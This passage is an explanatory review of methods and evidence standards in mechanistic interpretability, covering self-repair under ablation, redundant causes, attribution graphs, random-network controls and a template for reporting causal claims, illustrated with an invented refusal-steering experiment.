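*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reported compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), that study replaced activations with values from other prompts for the same task and found late MLPs that lower the logit of the leading token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) drew its replacement values from a wider range of text. It attributed part of the compensation to LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. If an ablation shortens the stream vector, this rescaling amplifies what is left. It attributed another part to a few late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head and oppose it less when it is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair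 is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and think that most apparent backups respond to the ablated component all the time, in proportion to its activation. If A is only ever 0 or 1, the rule B = 1 − A fits both a proportional component and one that switches on when A fails. At A = 0.5, the proportional component would give B = 0.5, while the other might still give 0.

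They tested intermediate values in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the core's activation on a scale, λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the right verdict. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

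E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

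If this is right, an ablation may hide less than it seems to. Suppose a head adds 4 to a logit, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 2, because the neuron no longer subtracts its 2. This might look as if the neuron repaired half the damage. The head's total effect is 2, so the ablation is misleading only as a measure of the head's direct contribution, which is 4.

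The evidence supports standing counterweights as an explanation for this task, but not yet a general theory of self-repair. The researchers studied one kind of question at one position in the text, and they selected directions whose output weights clearly favoured or opposed words for truth or falsity. The linear relationship also breaks down when they push the core beyond λ = −1.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until their suppression had almost disappeared. These results suggest that the compensation is a mixture of both effects. In another test, the paper removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads' response then barely increased, so losing that direct input can't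 by itself explain their response to a full ablation. The paper also found self-repair in OPT and Llama models, though the size of the repair didn't match the size of the contribution removed.

### Dependence along a chain

In 2024, Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers take tests of dependence for granted. These tests miss redundant causes, and they can also mislead researchers who join separate results into a chain. Even if B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output may not depend on A.

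Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Neither version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the boulder as a cause of survival, because without the boulder the hiker survives whether or not they duck.

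The same thing can happen with two neurons. Suppose A = 1, B = 2A, and the output is B − 2A, which is 0. Ablating A changes B from 2 to 0, and ablating B changes the output from 0 to −2. But ablating A leaves the output at 0, because both terms become 0. A diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the output also depends directly on A.

Mueller recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects, and keeping some components that affect later components without affecting the output. Keeping all of them would soon make the circuit unreadable. A study of Pythia-70M shows how this approach can be useful. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue a numbered list, but their circuit didn't show what activated it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on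 the next token. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts used more than how the model counts.

Mueller considers causal chains safer when the first variable can affect the last only through the middle one, as when the middle variable is the whole residual stream. Even then, the first variable may not affect the last. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), a neuron affects only the first entry, and the output depends only on the second. The neuron affects the stream and the stream affects the output, but the neuron doesn't affect the output. One of the guarantees Mueller cites from Halpern also requires that the first variable be able to produce every value of the middle one, which the neuron can't do because it can't change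 the second entry.

### Finding hidden causes

To find redundant causes, Mueller suggests activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In the overdetermined case, this works if there are prompts on which neither head writes "Mary", because setting either head to 1 then changes the output from 0 to 1. It also works for a backup if some prompts leave both heads inactive, for instance because they contain no name to copy. If every prompt contains the name, A is always 1, and activating B changes nothing. The method therefore needs the varied data that Mueller recommends. Even then, activating B shows only that it can produce the answer, not that it did so in the run under study.

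The thorough solution is to ablate sets of components, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The main and backup name movers total 11 heads, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size. Halpern proved that even under the modified definition, deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model.

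Mueller proposes greedy search as a compromise. It builds a set one component at a time, each time adding the one with the largest further effect. This takes much less computation, but it can fail at the first step when two heads are perfect substitutes, because ablating either one alone has no effect and so gives no reason to add it to the set.

Gong and colleagues offer a method that requires less compute when researchers already know the main components. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the normal model and once with the main components removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example with B = 1 − A, ablating B has no effect normally but changes the output by 1 once A is removed. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect either time. When the main components are the three name movers, the method requires only 284 evaluations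 of the model on a set of prompts.

The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly below chance. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method doesn't distinguish a backup from an overdetermining cause, because B's effect also grows from 0 to 1 if both heads were active from the start, so the researcher still has to check what B does in a normal run.

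Evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on copying repeated sequences. Adding the heads they selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the next strongest induction heads in only five. In separate tests, they measured repair directly in several kinds of circuit. The ranking agreed with these measurements in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

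The method also needs a starting set, which single ablations may fail to provide. Mueller says that in preemption, single ablations will find the main component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is imperfect, but if it compensates fully (B = 1 − A), ablating A has no effect either. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components in these models usually add up. Single ablations may therefore underestimate a component's effect more often than they miss it completely. But many studies keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 20% of the logit gap, a study of GPT-2 small would discard all three main name movers, even if it ablated them together.

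## Judging and reporting a published claim

Readers can rarely tell from the sentence reporting a result whether a threshold has discarded real causes. They see only a claim such as "this feature controls refusal" or "these heads are the circuit", and must work out from the methods which experiment supports it and whether the named cause is distinct from the effect.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

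Joshi and colleagues sort claims by their estimand, the quantity someone would have to know to settle the claim. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts. The reading along some direction is above 2 on 50 of the 100 prompts, and the model refuses 36 of those 50 but only 4 of the others. When a researcher sets the reading to 3 on every prompt, the model refuses 55. It still answers one harmful prompt that it had answered before the change.

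| Kind of claim | Estimand | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How often the model refuses at a given reading, compared with how often it refuses overall | 72% against 40% | The reading predicts refusal |
| Intervention effect | The average change in refusals when someone sets the reading | +15 percentage points | Setting the reading to 3 made the model refuse more often on these prompts |
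| Counterfactual about one run | The output on one prompt if the reading had been different | No change | A reading of 3 would not have made the model refuse this prompt |

The three results are compatible. If the reading's effect on refusals explained the whole association, setting the reading to 3 everywhere should have raised refusals to roughly 72, so something else probably affects both the reading and the refusals.

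Joshi and colleagues say that steering experiments reveal a "control handle". "The model has a refusal variable" is a stronger claim, about how the model normally decides whether to refuse. To support it, they would want the steering direction to work on other kinds of prompts, affect little besides refusal, and combine with other interventions as a causal model predicts.

A counterfactual claim also requires the researcher to infer any hidden factors that affected the original run and hold them fixed. For a claim about raw activations, the only such factor is the random draw that picks each token.

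The verb in a claim doesn't reliably show how strong the evidence is. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with the method behind it. In 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%), the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit", which suggests that it is the only one. In 23 of the 99, the gap was two steps, as when a paper says that a model "encodes" something because a probe can predict it.

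The figure of about half depends heavily on who classifies the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations, with human oversight. When seven language models classified the same claims from identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also ignored hedges such as "may encode", because it aimed to measure how a hurried reader could interpret the wording. Under its annotation rules, "encodes" is the strongest kind of claim, but in the checklist for researchers at the end of the paper, it is an association. A reader can therefore judge a claim that uses the word by the experiment behind it rather than by the verb.

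### An audit of thirty papers

Even the right kind of experiment supports a claim only under certain conditions. For example, if patching a direction works through a dormant unit, it doesn't show that the direction carries a variable. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call such conditions identification assumptions. They object that instead of stating these assumptions, papers often report a validation score, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output. A high score doesn't rule out that another circuit would score just as well.

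A May 2026 audit covers 30 papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Two people independently coded each paper from its title, abstract, venue, year and research area. They recorded whether the abstract made a causal claim, whether the paper stated its identification assumptions, whether it included a test that could have refuted the claim, and whether it used a validation score in place of the assumptions.

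None of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 relied on a validation score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The stricter count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on patching illusions had made activation patching researchers more careful.

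The zero is less informative than it looks, because coders who read only abstracts could not have found a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit in the same study is better evidence. One coder searched the main text of ten hand-picked papers and also found no such section, but six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions. The two coders in the larger audit often disagreed about what counts as stating an assumption (Cohen's κ was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The study shows that formal statements of assumptions are rare in the papers sampled, but it can't give a rate for the field or show that authors ignore the assumptions altogether.

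Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims causation or only association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list its identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

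Authors describing the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John would state their assumptions that the circuit includes every path that matters, that patching activates no parallel path, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They can also avoid an assumption by claiming less. For example, the claim "Ablating these heads lowered the logit difference on these prompts" doesn't require the circuit to be complete.

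The five requirements don't cover whether the cause and the effect are distinct. A paper could meet all five and still list a layer and its heads as separate causes, so a reader should apply the distinctness checklist first.

### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs need both kinds of scrutiny because they list hundreds of causes at once and trace their effects in a substitute for the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that one of the companion paper's findings is that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits.

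The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of directions, while a transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs will output. At layer ℓ it computes:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k  (a sum over the layers k up to and including ℓ)

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature that reads the stream at layer 3 can contribute to the MLP outputs at layer 3 and every later layer.

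Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

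To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues need a closer match, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original activations and logits exactly.

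As they acknowledge, this match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 on some prompt and the features contribute 7 of it. The local replacement model adds a fixed error term of 3, so it also outputs 10. If a researcher changes an earlier activation so that the features contribute only 5, the local replacement model outputs 5 + 3 = 8, but the original MLP might output 4.

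In the graph, the edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the linear paths between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. A pruning step typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers merge related features by hand into supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

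### Whether the nodes are distinct

| Node | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | Distinct from the other nodes | A researcher can change the token and set later features separately |
| Feature | Distinct from other features in the transcoder, but not always in the network | A layer has far more features than the network has numbers to set there |
| Error node | Distinct from the features only while its value is frozen | Its definition is the true MLP output minus the features' prediction |
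| Supernode | Not distinct from the features in it | It is a group of those features |
| Output logit | Distinct from a feature that the paper identifies by its weights | A researcher can set the feature and the logit separately |

The true MLP output is the sum of the prediction and the error, just as total cholesterol is the sum of its parts, so the three can't be set independently. If the output is 10 and the prediction is 7, the error must be 3. The graph avoids contradictory settings by leaving out the true output and giving error nodes no incoming edges. But in the original network, changing an earlier token would usually change the error too, so the graph omits any influence that passes through the error. A strong edge from an error node to the answer means that something unexplained in that MLP mattered on this prompt.

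A feature's label can also make a claim about it trivial. Researchers name a feature "say DAG" because it promotes the token "DAG", so reporting that "say DAG" features raise the logit for "DAG" adds little. A more informative finding is that features for "Digital" and "Analytics" help activate the "say DAG" features.

Supernodes raise the same problem, because researchers sometimes group features because their effects are similar. That similarity can't then count as a discovery about the group. The labels are also imprecise. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues defend including it on the grounds that it plays a relevant role on this prompt. That is reasonable, but it means the label may not fit the same features on other prompts.

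### From the replacement model to the network

An edge describes an effect in the local replacement model. To test whether the original network behaves the same way, Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature contributes to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, then run the remaining layers. They block knock-on effects within the range because a feature writes to many layers, and adding its vector at each one during a normal pass could count its effect twice.

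The model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph shows one path from "sport" and another from "Michael Jordan". Suppressing either supernode had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected if the paths are separate.

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has parallel paths, some for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. When they suppressed those for a final 9, it answered 91. That counts against explaining the 8 in 98 as the last digit of 9 + 9, because the same reasoning would predict 92, from 6 + 6. They warn against reading much into these numbers, and they describe their interventions overall as generally consistent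 with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

These experiments intervene on the original network, so they are much stronger evidence than the graph alone. But they usually set a feature to the negative of its normal activation, which JumpReLU never produces, so they show what happens outside the normal range. In the acronym experiments, the researchers also chose the range of layers that suppressed the answer most, so the effects they report are at the upper end of what they could have found.

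The frozen attention patterns are a more serious limit. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph can't show. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so those experiments can't test this. A fair report would be "suppressing these features changed the answer while attention stayed fixed". If attention could respond, the effect might be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

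Later tools make these claims easier to check. Anthropic's open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and lets users set features to any value. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Anyone with a model's weights can also repeat an intervention and let the attention patterns change in response.

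### A high-level cause in a 2026 study

Eftekharizadeh's study of explanations tested the influence of a high-level variable, the option an expert had supposedly chosen. Replacing this variable's value passed the test in Llama-3.2-1B, so a less careful writer might have written "the expert's choice, as the model represents it, affects its explanation".

| Checklist question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
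| Identity | No | One variable is a value inside the network and the other is a set of output probabilities |
| Parthood | No | Neither contains the other |
| Definition | No for the pair, but yes for a larger set | The direction came from the model's states and not from its explanations, but the cue and the answer together define whether the expert agrees |
| Implication | No | Any value along the direction is compatible with any output probabilities |
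| Presupposition | No | The output probabilities exist whatever the cue is |

The two variables are distinct, so the claim could be true. But the explanation might depend on whether the expert agrees with the answer rather than on which option the expert chose. Comparing two cues that name different options, both of which disagree with the answer, would distinguish these possibilities.

The evidence is an average intervention effect, which is the right kind for this claim. But erasing the cue failed the test, and the edits to the cue were larger than the edits to the control. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that replacing the value along this direction changed the explanation's next-token probabilities, not that the expert's choice was the cause.

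### Whether theory can choose the variables

Some researchers think that no theory can supply labels such as "the expert's choice". On this view, causal inference begins only after someone has defined the variables, and the only way to tell whether a variable means what its name suggests is to look at examples. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has similarly argued that whether obesity causes death depends on how a person's weight is changed. Methods that learn features without labels don't avoid the problem, because someone still chooses the data and the training objective. Supporters of this view want researchers to publish a definition of each variable, have people check samples against it, and let others dispute the results.

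Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely its computations over learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about the network's internals as well as its outputs. But researchers still have to decide how to compare a step such as "the first pair is equal" with a list of activation values, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map between the two can make almost any algorithm match.

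Joshi and colleagues hope that theorems about which variables can be recovered from a given kind of data will help. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Some methods provably recover each variable, except for its scale and order, when the two vary independently enough. Such a guarantee doesn't show that the network uses the variable or that the variable has been named correctly. For example, a feature that separates honest from dishonest answers might track formality if the honest answers in the sample are also more formal.

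Judging a claim seems to require both theory and human checking, and each has limits. Researchers can use theory to reject a proposed variable, for example because it fails independent fixability or because its different realisers have different effects, but not to decide what they should want to know or what an English word means. Someone who checks a "starts with S" latent by reading only the examples on which it is active would approve the label and never see that it is inactive on "short", where another latent has absorbed the feature. A written rubric doesn't guarantee that people will judge alike, as the low agreement between Lin and Liu's coders shows, but publishing one lets others find out where they disagree.

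### Findings in random networks

Even a well-defined variable can appear to matter by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some regions seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. A researcher who tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level should expect about seven false positives if none of the heads matters.

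Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem. Several of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe trained on the activations of a randomised BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance.

They propose comparing a result with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network:

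p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

The test compares a trained network's score with the scores of random networks. The score can be a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the network's output. The test was first applied to probes for sentiment. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

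The sentiment result is weaker evidence against those probes than it sounds. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. After a standard correction for testing 12 layers, a layer could pass only with at least 239 random networks. A failed test with 20 may only mean that the study used too few.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. It can show that a result depends on training, but showing that the named variable is responsible requires a control specific to that variable. They also distinguish the effect of a specified intervention on a component, which has one correct value, from the claim that a mechanism is located there. More data makes the estimate of the effect more precise, but several locations may still fit the results equally well.

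### A template for reporting a claim

The example continues the made-up experiment on refusals, with further invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | The reading along direction d in the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of the prompt |
| Effect | Whether the model refuses, as judged by two people who read every answer |
| Distinctness | The model can refuse or answer at any reading; d comes from the activations on harmful and harmless prompts, not from its effect on refusals |
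| Intervention | We set the reading to 3, kept everything at right angles to d unchanged, and let all later layers respond |
| Scope | An average over 100 English prompts in one model |
| Result and control | Refusals rose from 40 to 55; with a direction fitted to scrambled labels and edits of the same size, they rose to 43 |
| Name of the variable | We call it "the reading along d", because we have not tested whether it represents harmfulness |
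| Main assumption | The edit activates no dormant path; a later unit that is active only in edited runs would count against this |
| Claim | Setting the reading along d to 3 made the model refuse more often on these prompts |
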